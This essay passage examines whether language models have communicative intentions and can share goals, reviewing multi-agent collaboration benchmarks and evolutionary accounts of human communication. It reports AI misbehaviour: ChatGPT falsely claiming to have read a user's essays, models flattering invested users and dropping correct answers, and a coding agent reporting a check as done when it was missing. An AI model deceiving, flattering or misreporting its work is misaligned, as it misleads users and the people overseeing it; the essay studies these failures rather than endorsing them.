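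One answer is that it meant nothing. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy point out that a model might learn to represent people's communicative intentions in order to predict their words, without forming any of its own. This distinction applies to Kwon's probe, which detects the user's intention and not the model's. They also note that "here" and "I" have nothing suitable to refer to when a model writes them. But that point is about reference, and a system with no location could still choose its words to make someone believe something.

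Another answer is that only a simulated character had an intention. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model plays characters, much as an actor does. An actor playing Iago doesn't want to deceive Othello, although Iago does. ChatGPT may have been playing a conscientious editor, who would say that she had read the essays. Baggio and Murphy suggest that it might make sense to treat the character, rather than the model, as a member of our linguistic community.

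A functional account attributes an intention to any system with a state that functions as one. That state would have to represent what the reader is supposed to believe, guide the choice of words towards that result, and lead to another attempt if the reader misunderstood. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen raise the possibility that models have "lightweight" intentions, but acknowledge that they have no clear argument for this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that there is no reason to believe in such intentions without an explanation of how models could form even implicit ones.

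In *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, Gvoždiak (2026) argues that human-centred theories fit language models poorly and recommends probabilistic ones such as the Rational Speech Act model. These could describe how well a language model's words suit a listener, but they would not show whether the language model has a goal that explains its choice of words.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Interpretability research could help determine whether language models have communicative intentions. Researchers would look for an internal state that represents what the reader should come to believe, then replace it with the corresponding state from another conversation, as they have done with representations of characters' beliefs in stories. If the model then pursued the new aim in different wordings and corrected the reader's misunderstandings, it would have an intention in the functional sense.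 If careful searches kept finding only representations of what text usually comes next, the view that models have no intentions would become more plausible.

To tell whether ChatGPT lied to Guinzburg, researchers would need to know whether it represented the fact that it had not opened the links, and whether it chose its words to make her think it had. If it did neither, it said something false without lying.

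To tell a character's intention from the model's, researchers could give the same model different roles, such as a flattering editor and a blunt one. An aim that persisted through every role, such as winning the user's approval, would belong to the model, while one that changed with the role would belong to the character. The difference may not matter much to the person using the model. A theatre audience knows that Iago is fictional, but Guinzburg had no reason to think that the editor was a fictional character.

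Post-training makes a lasting aim of this kind more likely. In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the next word, regardless of how that word would affect anyone. Developers then often have people rate the model's answers and adjust it to favour the highly rated ones, so its effect on readers helps determine what it writes. Tolstaya and colleagues described human feedback as a form of partner choice, the social setting that Heintz and Scott-Phillips think made human communication possible.

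However, this training rewards a model for winning approval, not directly for informing anyone, and people sometimes approve of answers that mislead them. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots praise work more when the user is invested in it, and often abandon correct answers when challenged. If feedback gives models a goal about readers' minds, the goal may be to please readers, with informing them only one way to do so.

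It is less clear how much post-training improves a model's ability to recognise intentions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models and models with some kinds of fine-tuning do better at pragmatics. But Kwon could detect the user's intention in models that had only learned to predict text. Post-training may therefore change how models respond to an intention more than whether they recognise it.

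### Whether the forecast failed

Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as meeting the challenge of ostensive communication. If it means building a system that starts with goals about other minds and learns words to achieve them, developers of the leading models did not meet it, because they began with text and added feedback later. The forecast then implies that their models should have fallen well short of human competence, and that looks mostly wrong. Models still make mistakes about what people imply, but the tests that show the largest gaps also tend to exaggerate them, and the models tested already have stronger successors.

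Alternatively, a system might meet the challenge by any route that gives it the right goals and a model of other people's goals. The forecast is then much less likely to be wrong, but it can't be tested as worded. Heintz and Scott-Phillips did not say how to check for these abilities separately from competence in language, so anyone could respond to a fluent model by saying it must have met the challenge. Experiments on models' internal states could provide a separate check.

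Language models may be learning to handle communicative intentions by predicting text. Nearly all the text they learn from was written by people trying to inform, persuade or amuse someone, and a model can predict it better by working out what the writer was trying to do. The evidence that models recognise intentions is stronger than the evidence that they have them. Ackerman and Slater both told their models what to aim for, so their results show that models can pursue a goal about someone else's beliefs, but not that a model would set out to inform anyone without instructions or a reward. Readiness to inform others is also where apes fall furthest short of human infants.

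## Whether language models can share a goal and build common ground

Two people carrying a table through a doorway need a shared goal as well as good guesses about each other's beliefs. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models can cooperate this way in pairs and teams.

### The layers of agency beneath a shared goal

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) argues that people who want AI to be more human-like could learn from the way agency evolved. The animal ancestors of humans made decisions in a series of distinct ways, each more complex than the last. Humans then came to act together and to coordinate through language. Developers reverse this order with language models, training them first on language and then to act.

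Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, describes the layers:

- **Goal-directed agency** arose in the first vertebrates, and lizards are the living example. The animal pursues a goal much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, and decides only whether to act.
- **Intentional agency** arose in the first mammals. A squirrel can imagine several actions and choose between them before it moves.
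- **Metacognitive agency** arose in the first great apes. A chimpanzee can look back at a decision and reconsider it in the light of new information.
- **Shared agency** arose in early humans, who made decisions with a partner or a group and held each other to them.

A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little of this, but an agent that works on a task for hours or days has more. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs that play cooperative games. The models ran each program, studied the results and revised it. They also recorded in a ledger the hypothesis behind each change and their reasons for keeping or rejecting it. This comes close to the first three layers in function, although the researchers required the ledger and supplied the tools.

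Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that humans and other animals can revise even their final goals, while AI agents form their own plans and sub-goals but still get most of their final goals from people. I doubt that this difference prevents an agent from sharing a goal, because two employees can make a project a joint one even if their manager assigned it to them.

Children don't need all the lower layers in place before they develop joint agency. In Tomasello's timeline, joint agency appears at 9 to 12 months and metacognitive agency only at three or four years. So the layers are a useful list of things to look for in an artificial agent, but it may not have to acquire them in the order they evolved, and it may be able to cooperate well in some less human way.

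### What a test of a shared goal has to contain

According to *Instrumental Robots*, philosophers who study joint action agree that it requires a shared intention. Nobody can observe a shared intention directly, but researchers can design a task that is hard to complete without cooperating.

A test of whether language models can share a goal should give each partner information and abilities the other lacks, so that they have to tell each other what they know and coordinate their actions. The task should leave room for misunderstandings, because partners who never have to repair one might have been lucky. Neither partner should be able to succeed alone, or a strong one could make up for a weak one. Researchers also need to know how well a single agent does with all the information and tools, because otherwise they can't tell poor cooperation from poor puzzle-solving.

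*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to adapt Tomasello's ideas to machines. It used simple grid worlds in which an artificial agent might have to follow a pointing gesture or take over its partner's role. The partners followed scripts, so they could be used to test whether an agent understood a cue, but they couldn't negotiate a plan or detect that they and the agent had misunderstood each other.

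### Four puzzles for pairs of GPT-4o

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) adapted four tasks from research on human conversation. They ran each task 100 times with two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, allowing 30 turns to succeed. They then ran each task another 50 times with extra instructions about how to collaborate.

| Puzzle | What the partners have | Success | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
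| Tangrams | One sees a row of four abstract figures, and the other has to reproduce it without seeing it | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees the same picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |
| All four | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

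The pairs were worst at recovering from mistakes. Conversations still going at turn 12 had a 37% chance of success, and those still going at turn 20 had a 19% chance. Agents failed to use feedback in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. In one tangram game, an agent learned that two of its four figures were wrong, tried another arrangement, and then resubmitted the first. In a grid game, a tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents said the grids matched and blamed the tool.

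GPT-4o sometimes gave up a correct position as soon as its partner disagreed. People tend instead to favour their own perspective, even when they know that a partner sees something else. When a description fails, people often try another or swap roles, but the agents repeated themselves with small variations. Hernandez and Wilson rely on excerpts to show that GPT-4o gave in to its partner, and do not count how often it happened. They also compare the agents with people in earlier studies, not with people who solved these puzzles.

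The added instructions told GPT-4o, for example, never to resubmit a failed answer and to change strategy after two failures. The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), though it was not significant on any of the four puzzles alone. Telling GPT-4o to pay attention to feedback gave it no new ability, so some of its failures must have come from not using abilities it already had.

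Hernandez and Wilson wanted to study how collaboration breaks down, not to compare models, and the success rates are weak evidence of what models could do by late 2026. They also report no solo scores, so the low result for tangrams may be partly due to GPT-4o having trouble seeing the figures.

### Why two copies can do worse than one

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models six-by-six mazes to solve alone and in pairs. In the paired version, each partner had a copy with about half of the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The partners had to agree on every move but could talk in any way they liked. In one of the solo versions, a single model received both incomplete copies, so it had the same information as a pair but didn't need to talk to a partner.

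The researchers gave partial credit for getting close:

score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

About half the models solved nearly every maze when they were given all of it. Having to combine two incomplete copies of a maze lowered the scores of about a third of the models, and working with an identical partner lowered the scores of almost all of them. Scores fell most for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

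In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 each used a sensible convention for coordinates, but they had not made either convention part of their common ground. The first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent detected that they were describing different squares when they discussed other positions.

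OpenAI's o3 avoided this by starting the conversation with a complete scheme for describing the maze, giving its starting position and asking for what it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve mazes alone, explained its symbols but proposed no scheme. Across many conversations, pairs that did more of this groundwork scored higher. When a strong model took the first few turns and a weaker one then replaced it, the weaker model also did much better, so it could evidently use common ground that it would not have built itself.

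### Coding agents and broken promises

Software is a more realistic setting for the same problem. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent adding both features.

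The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and this made their edits less likely to conflict. But pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit, then failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as not answering a direct question.

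Khatua and colleagues suggest that caution learned in training may be part of the problem. A model that talks to strangers has good reason to distrust claims it can't check, but an agent that can't see its partner's files has to trust the partner's description of them. The successful pairs often got around this by being specific, either agreeing on exact line numbers or offering each other two fully worked-out plans to choose from.

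This test lacks one feature of a good test of a shared goal, the need for a partner, because one agent could do both jobs. It measures how much adding a partner hurts performance. Khatua and colleagues also didn't test human pairs under the same restrictions, so the test can't show how much better people would do.

### What newer models and larger teams still get wrong

The gap has narrowed since then. The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports a run from May with GPT-5.5. This time, pairs of agents could share work through git, a system programmers use to combine their changes. In another arrangement, one agent was in charge of the other, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad.

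| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two equal partners with git | 51% |
| One agent alone | 56% |
| A leader and a member with shared notes | 61% |

GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than GPT-5, but the tools also changed, so the two runs don't show how much each change contributed to the gain. The shared task list and scratchpad clearly helped. On a sample of about 50 tasks, the leader and member passed 31 with both, but only 20 without the task list and 15 without the scratchpad. These shared notes partly served as common ground, because each agent could look up what the other had done instead of remembering or inferring it.

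The remaining failures came mostly from combining the work, and the merged code often didn't run. In 32% of the equal pairs, the two agents submitted identical code. CooperBench explains that they kept copying each other's changes until only one of the two features was left. This resembles GPT-4o giving way to its partner, although nobody has shown that the two problems have the same cause.

Small models still struggle to collaborate through free conversation. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it could see the whole maze, but agents that exchanged unrestricted messages almost never succeeded. They could do better by exchanging probabilities. Longer messages gave the next agent more information but also more to sort through.

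Stronger models cope better with larger groups. In a small trial by Khatua and colleagues, success fell from 68.6% to 30.0% when the number of agents rose from two to four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning in teams of two to four agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady as teams grew, while weaker models declined more sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 84.8% of the tasks overall. Coordination still improved when a single planner could see what every agent saw, so having to pass information between agents still hurt coordination.

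Much larger teams of agents can also do useful work. Chirra and colleagues cite OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, on which about 10,000 agents collaborated. But a team can succeed because someone divides the work well and checks the results, so this achievement doesn't show how well any two of the agents understood each other.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

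An agent can answer questions about its partner correctly and still be a poor partner, so scores on one skill are a poor guide to the other. In Khatua and colleagues' study, the most common failure was that agents had the information about their partner's plans but didn't act on it. Slater and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-5, which was better at changing characters' beliefs than at answering questions about them.

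*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) separates predicting a partner's actions from coordinating with them in a single task. Two agents built on language models worked in simulated kitchens with partners who switched between jobs such as plating and washing. The agents predicted their partner's next job about equally well, but the one that kept updating its beliefs about the partner more often chose a job that complemented the partner's and less often duplicated it. Even this agent didn't always act on its predictions, and several systems that had learned by trial and error, without a language model, did better in most of the kitchens.

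Chirra and colleagues tested adaptation to strangers. Two agents that practise together can settle on private habits that are useless with anyone else, much as a couple may have signals that no guest would understand. The researchers therefore paired programs from separate runs, which had never met. Models had written these programs in advance, after testing them only against copies of themselves. In one version of the cooking game Overcooked, partners had to work out a convention while they played, and the scores were:

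| Method | With its practice partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice against itself | 145 | −81 |
| Earlier method that did best with strangers | 35 | 6 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

The models' programs scored only barely lower when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Their scores fell further in some other kitchens, including a wider version of this one, where GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 214 to 177. The unfamiliar partners in the table came from the same model, which may have made them easier to anticipate, but the programs also worked with programs from other model families. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's kitchen layouts, so it probably hadn't memorised good strategies for them.

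The models could also learn conventions from a description. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and experienced players agree beforehand on what each hint will mean. Chirra and colleagues gave models a written account of one such system. When paired with a bot that follows the system, the resulting programs played better than those built with earlier methods for coordinating with strangers.

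In an earlier study, models such as GPT-5.2 wrote programs that coordinated badly, even in simple games. Stronger general models fixed this with the help of tools for testing and revising their programs, although many researchers had expected that only new learning methods would. This is evidence against the idea that artificial agents need a specially built social layer to coordinate. But the programs' rules were fixed before they met a partner, and the programs did not talk. They show that a model can plan for a partner it has never met, but they don't test whether it can notice during a conversation that it and its partner mean different things by "row".

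### Whether agents need a drive to be understood

Tomasello's account includes motives as well as skills. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, propose that humans evolved a drive both to understand others and to have others understand them, even when there is nothing else to gain. They think ChatGPT may understand language but lacks this drive, because a model never exposed to language would not try to invent it.

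To find out what such a drive could consist of, they simulated an experiment that psychologists had run with people. Two players each move a marker around a circle and feel a buzz when they touch the other player, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that follows the other player at a fixed distance. Both players feel the buzz only when they touch each other. People find each other this way and spend most of their time interacting.

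Fernando and colleagues first gave artificial agents a form of curiosity. Each agent predicted, with confidence *p*, whether the next step would bring a buzz. It received a reward of 1 − *p* when the prediction was right and *p*ⁿ when it was wrong, so the reward was highest when a confident prediction failed. Curious agents did not come to prefer each other, because they could always surprise themselves with ordinary objects.

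The researchers then rewarded agents for influencing each other. They used mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one series of events reduces uncertainty about another:

reward = Δ*I*(what I felt; what I did next) + Δ*I*(what I did; what I felt next)

The first term rewards an agent for responding to its partner, and the second for getting a response. Each Δ*I* is the mutual information over the last 20 short stretches of play minus the mutual information over the earliest 15 of those 20, so an agent earns the reward only while the connection is growing stronger. With this reward, agents spent most of their contact time on each other. Rewards for imitating and for provoking imitation had the same effect.

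The drive to interact also helped when only one agent had something to gain. The first agent had information about which half of the circle the second should be in and earned points when it was there, while the second earned nothing for going. The second agent cooperated only when the agents had the drive, which let the first guide it by making interaction rewarding in the correct half. This worked less well when the drive was only to influence the other agent and not to respond to it.

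These agents fall far short of an infant who points out a lost hole-puncher. They had nothing to communicate about except each other, and each learned to interact with only one partner. The reward also measures whether two agents' behaviour depends on each other's, not whether either has understood anything correctly, so a pair could earn it with a routine of responses specific to the two of them. An agent rewarded for responding is also easy to steer, as the second agent was, whether or not being steered benefits it.

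### Whether trained helpfulness is a substitute

Developers already give models something like a cooperative motive by training them to be helpful. Davidson and colleagues write that most research on collaboration has tried to make models better assistants, and that it is unclear how much of this progress carries over to collaboration between agents.

Helping someone is also different from sharing a goal with them, because an assistant can do whatever its user asks without tracking whether the two of them are succeeding. In a joint task, if an agent accepts whatever its partner says, the partner learns nothing from its agreement and can't use it to establish what they both know. Training for helpfulness may have made GPT-4o too compliant in the puzzles, but Hernandez and Wilson did not test this.

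Toddlers' attempts to restart an interrupted game suggest a better test of motive. In one of the failures that Khatua and colleagues describe, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply. Both then continued with assumptions that might have been incompatible. Researchers could interrupt one agent during a task its partner could finish alone, and see whether the partner tries to bring it back. They could also give an agent information that only its partner needs, and see whether the agent shares it without being asked.

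An instruction may be enough for a well-defined task. Chirra and colleagues told their models to write programs that would work with unknown partners, and the best models did. Khatua and colleagues think that further training that rewards joint success could make agents' rare good habits, such as dividing up roles and confirming the division, more common. Neither method would necessarily lead an agent to start cooperating when nobody had told it that it had a partner.

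## Why evolution rarely produced these abilities, and what that implies for AI

Telling others something useful takes effort and may help a rival, so people's readiness to do it needs an evolutionary explanation. Their readiness to believe what they hear needs one too. These explanations matter for the argument about AI because that argument holds only if an ability evolution rarely produced is also hard to build.

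### When listening stops paying

A signal between animals lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. *Expression unleashed* gives the example of poisonous butterflies whose wing patterns warn predators not to eat them. Some harmless species have evolved the same pattern, so predators that avoid it miss some butterflies they could safely eat. They still benefit from avoiding it as long as enough of the butterflies with the pattern are poisonous. If the mimics became too common, predators would do better to ignore the pattern, and it would stop protecting the poisonous species too.

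Human listeners face the same problem. Suppose a listener gains 1 by believing a true message, loses 4 by believing a false one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring a message. If a proportion *p* of messages are true, the average gain from believing them is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

Suppose a listener gains 1 from believing a true message and loses 4 from believing a false one. Believing messages then benefits the listener on average only if more than 80% of them are true. At 90% the listener gains an average of 0.5 per message, and at 70% the listener loses 0.5. The threshold rises with the harm a false message does. If that harm is 99 times the benefit of a true message, as it might be when the subject is whether a berry is poisonous, more than 99% of messages must be true. Below the threshold, listeners do better to ignore everyone, and then honest speakers have no reason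 to talk.

Many animal signals avoid the problem of deception by covering only subjects on which sender and receiver want the same thing. A honeybee dances to tell close relatives where the flowers are, and gains nothing by misleading them. Other signals are hard to fake. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, describes red deer stags that roar at each other before a fight. How loudly and how long a stag can roar shows how strong it is, so its rival can rely on the roar.

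Speaking takes little effort, and people can talk about anything, including past events and distant places that the listener can't check. Suppose 95% of messages are true when speaker and listener have the same interests, but only 50% are true when their interests conflict. If their interests conflict in a third of all messages, 80% of messages are true overall. A listener who believes everything then only breaks even if believing a false message does four times as much harm as believing a true one does good. If a larger share of messages involves conflicting interests, believing everything does the listener more harm than good. Speakers can also choose the subject on which a lie would benefit them most.

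### How vigilance and reputation could keep people honest

Epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge which messages to believe, can make listening worthwhile even among frequent liars. Suppose half of all messages are false, and believing a false one does four times as much harm as believing a true one does good. A listener who believes every true message still comes out ahead if they believe fewer than a quarter of the false ones.

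A simple form of vigilance is to compare a message with what you already believe and keep your own view if the two conflict. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses this to explain why people often give advice too little weight. The habit protects them from some lies but also makes them reject some truths. They can reject fewer truths by trusting advisers they know to be honest and competent, or by listening to an adviser's arguments. Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, expects many beliefs that people get from others to be false even when communication is working as it should. Selection allows this because it requires only that people gain on average.

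Vigilance filters out lies but gives speakers no reason to tell the truth unless they lose something by lying. Partner choice could create that loss, because people can stop cooperating with liars. Suppose a lie gains the speaker 2 units of benefit, and half of all liars get caught and lose a partner. Lying then benefits the speaker on average only if the partnership was worth less than 4 units. Someone who relies on the same partners for food, protection and help with children will usually have more than that to lose. This works only if listeners are vigilant, because a liar whom nobody catches keeps a good reputation.

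Heintz and Scott-Phillips argue that open communication evolved partly because it puts the speaker's reputation at stake. If Peter sees Mary eat some berries, tries them and falls ill, she can say that she was only hungry. But if she caught his eye and mimed eating them, he can blame her. Her openness is therefore a kind of commitment, which gives Peter a reason to assume that the message is worth his attention. Each stage, from useful hints to open messages to listeners who expect relevance, would have benefited those who took part. Open communication could therefore have evolved gradually, although this doesn't show that our ancestors followed this path.

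### Why humans came to depend on one another

Reputation matters only to those who need partners, so the theory still has to explain why our ancestors needed them so much more than other apes do. Tomasello and co-workers have proposed that our ancestors needed partners to get food. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017), early humans began to depend on foraging together about 2 million years ago and fully relied on it by about 400,000 years ago. Anyone who needs a hunting partner has a reason to keep that partner alive and well informed. Individuals who took more than their share would have had trouble finding partners later.

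Bickerton and Szathmáry (2011) favour a more specific trigger in *Confrontational scavenging as a possible source for language and cooperation*. They think our ancestors took carcasses from other predators, and that something like this, which happened only in the human line, is needed to explain both language and the scale of human cooperation. Neither version of the food hypothesis explains why infants point things out to people at 12 months, many years before they can hunt or scavenge.

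Other great ape mothers raise their young almost entirely alone, whereas fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of human childcare after early infancy. The cooperative breeding hypothesis is that this shared care favoured infants who were good at reading the people around them and keen to appeal to them, because those infants received more care (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020, *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*).

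Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that shared childcare began early in human evolution and made it possible for large brains to evolve. Large brains take a long time to grow, which slows reproduction, but mothers who have help can give birth more often. Burkart and colleagues also report that primates that share more childcare are more inclined to help others unprompted. However, marmosets share childcare and have nothing like language, so shared childcare can't be enough to produce language. It may have had a different effect on our ancestors because they already had the social understanding of an ape.

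Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera combine the two hypotheses. They start from Tomasello's view that joint attention combines an understanding of goals, which other apes also have, with a wish to share feelings. In their account, joint attention first helped infants get care. They kept the ability as they grew up and, as adults, used it to forage together.

Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, finds two gaps in this account, at least if it describes the order in which these traits evolved. First, joint attention requires some grasp of what another person thinks about your thoughts. There is little evidence that other apes have this, and a wish to share feelings would not provide it. Second, infants could gain care through joint attention only if adults already felt closer to those who shared attention with them. It is hard to see why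 adults would have evolved this response before joint attention existed.

Planer therefore puts foraging first. Adults learned to share goals and attention because they needed to work together, and selection later made these abilities more reliable and more rewarding. Shared childcare then favoured children who developed them earlier. Infants have less demanding ways to charm adults, such as being plump, but joint attention both charms adults and helps infants learn. This order avoids both gaps. It also implies that the first steps needed no special mutation, because Planer thinks individuals were probably responding flexibly to a new way of life.

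Others emphasise teaching, since it is hard to learn to make a complicated tool just by watching. Children learn to recite numbers before they know what counting is for, so they have to assume the teacher has a good reason. They even copy pointless steps, such as tapping a box before opening it, if someone demonstrates them deliberately. Researchers have not consistently found this copying in chimpanzees or bonobos.

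Heintz and Scott-Phillips regard teaching and shared childcare as special cases of partner choice. They compare looking for the single most important use of communication to asking whether upright movement evolved for running, jogging or walking. Almost any kind of cooperation would fit their theory, which makes it easier to accept but harder to test.

Beecher also lists many causes, including hunting, gathering, childcare and perhaps war, but thinks language required speakers and listeners to have nearly identical interests. Heintz and Scott-Phillips think it required some conflict too, because otherwise nobody would have needed vigilance. Honeybees are a problem for any theory that relies on shared interests alone, because bees in a hive have very little reason to deceive each other, yet they communicate about hardly anything but food.

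### Two ways for an ability to be rare

These hypotheses disagree about what made cooperative communication useful to our ancestors. They say much less about how hard it was for evolution to produce it once it was useful. The difference matters because an ability can be rare for either reason:

chance that a lineage evolves an ability = chance that selection favours it × chance that evolution then produces it

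Suppose one lineage in 10,000 evolves some ability. The ability might be useful in only one lineage in 10,000 and evolve whenever it is useful, or it might be useful in all of them but so hard to evolve that only one in 10,000 succeeds. Its rarity would give AI developers reason to worry only in the second case, because they choose what to train a model for and can therefore make the ability useful themselves.

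Beecher's main evidence suggests that the first factor was small. People have taught individual animals simplified versions of human language, but no species is known to use anything comparable in the wild. Catalogues of a species' signals usually list no more than about 25. Beecher doubts that animals are unable to produce or tell apart more, and concludes that most species lack a way of life in which unrelated individuals depend heavily on each other.

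This evidence is limited because the animals learned symbols and rules that people had already invented. They may be able to use a simple code without being able to create one. But language models also learn from text that people have already written, so for them too the relevant question is how hard it is to learn the skill from others who have it.

Heintz and Scott-Phillips think dogs evolved a readiness to assume that when people try to get their attention, it is worth attending. People have mostly treated dogs well over many generations, so a dog that paid attention when its owner wanted it to would usually have benefited. Dogs show this sensitivity early in life, and differences between dogs in this trait are highly heritable. Some of their advantage over apes in pointing tests comes from how researchers ran the tests, and dogs probably don't interpret people the way other people do.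 Still, their example suggests that at least one part of human communication can evolve in a distant relative when conditions favour it.

Developers can train a model only towards a result they can measure. To reward a model for informing people, they need to know whether its statements are true and whether the person learned something new from them. If raters can't check an answer, they may reward one that merely sounds right. The honesty problem then returns in training, because the model is rewarded for the listener's approval instead of the listener's gain. This engineering problem comes from the difficulty of checking answers, so we can't judge how hard it is from the number of species that evolved language.

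### What evolution can say about engineering

Some philosophers and technologists have argued in the opposite direction, that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it did so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. We therefore can't tell from our existence alone whether our evolution was easy or extraordinarily lucky.

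Abilities that evolved outside the human line are better evidence of how easily evolution produces an ability. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. When you learn that bats have it, the second possibility becomes 100 times as likely as the first, because humans could have existed on a planet without echolocation. You can't reason this way about language, since nobody without it could ask the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites octopuses, crows and elephants, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours.

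This reasoning assumes that we should think of ourselves as a random sample of all observers. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a rival assumption, that our existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. On that view, intelligence almost certainly evolves fairly easily, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. Some people find it suspicious that such a strong conclusion follows from so little evidence about biology.

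Shulman and Bostrom are confident that our ancestors have passed no more than one hard step since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. To see roughly why, suppose there were four hard steps and the last was very recent. In the standard model, the other three were equally likely to fall at any point in the Earth's history of about 4,500 million years, so the chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years is about 3 × 6 / 4,500, or 0.4%.

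So if unlimited nesting and shared intentionality arose after that separation as distinct changes, it is unlikely that both were hard steps. Anyone who defends premise 2, that the rare part of language was social, therefore has to accept that grammar was probably not a hard step too. The timing doesn't show which of the two was a hard step, and it is also consistent with neither being one. It also can't distinguish a long wait for the right way of life from a long wait for the right mutations, because both would look the same.

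Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons why engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection in our past acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Larger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. An engineer can reward the wanted skill directly and set tests that get gradually harder.

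These savings might still not be enough if engineers had to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Developers of language models avoided repeating that search by training on what people had written. Even the second factor therefore overstates how hard their task was, because it measures the difficulty of reaching an ability without learning from someone who already has it.

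### Small differences from apes and a hard engineering problem

Heintz and Scott-Phillips describe the differences in social cognition between humans and other great apes as "graded and relatively few", yet they think building a machine that communicates openly is a challenge "deeper and far harder than presently appreciated". These views seem to conflict, because one would expect so few differences to be easier for engineers to add.

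But apes already understand a good deal about what others want and see, and they use this to compete, form alliances and ask for food. If developing these abilities is most of the work, a small addition could turn an ape's social cognition into a human's, but engineers would have to supply these abilities in a machine too. Heintz and Scott-Phillips compare apes that learn to follow human signals to people who learn to swing from trees. People aren't built for swinging, but training helps them because they already have arms and hands, whereas it wouldn't help a fish.

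This resolves the conflict but weakens the argument about AI, which needs the same thing to be both rare and hard to build. On this reading, the hard part is social cognition that all great apes share, and the rare human addition is comparatively small. We would then be unable to infer from the engineering difficulty that the rare part was hard to evolve, or to infer the engineering difficulty from the rarity.

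Language models also seem to have acquired part of the foundation in an unexpected way. They can track what characters have seen and believe, though less reliably in long or unusual stories, and they learned much of this from text. Heintz and Scott-Phillips were probably right that the foundation is large, but they seem to have underestimated how much of it a system could learn from what people write.

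Text may still provide an uneven foundation for these abilities. A model learns about others mostly from descriptions, whereas an ape lives among them and loses food or gets injured when it makes mistakes. This difference may explain why the pairs of coding agents that Khatua and colleagues tested so often had the right information about a partner but failed to act on it. Developers can choose to train models on joint tasks, which could provide some of the missing experience.

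### Whether powerful AI needs these abilities

An AI system might become very capable without sharing goals or wanting to inform anyone. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

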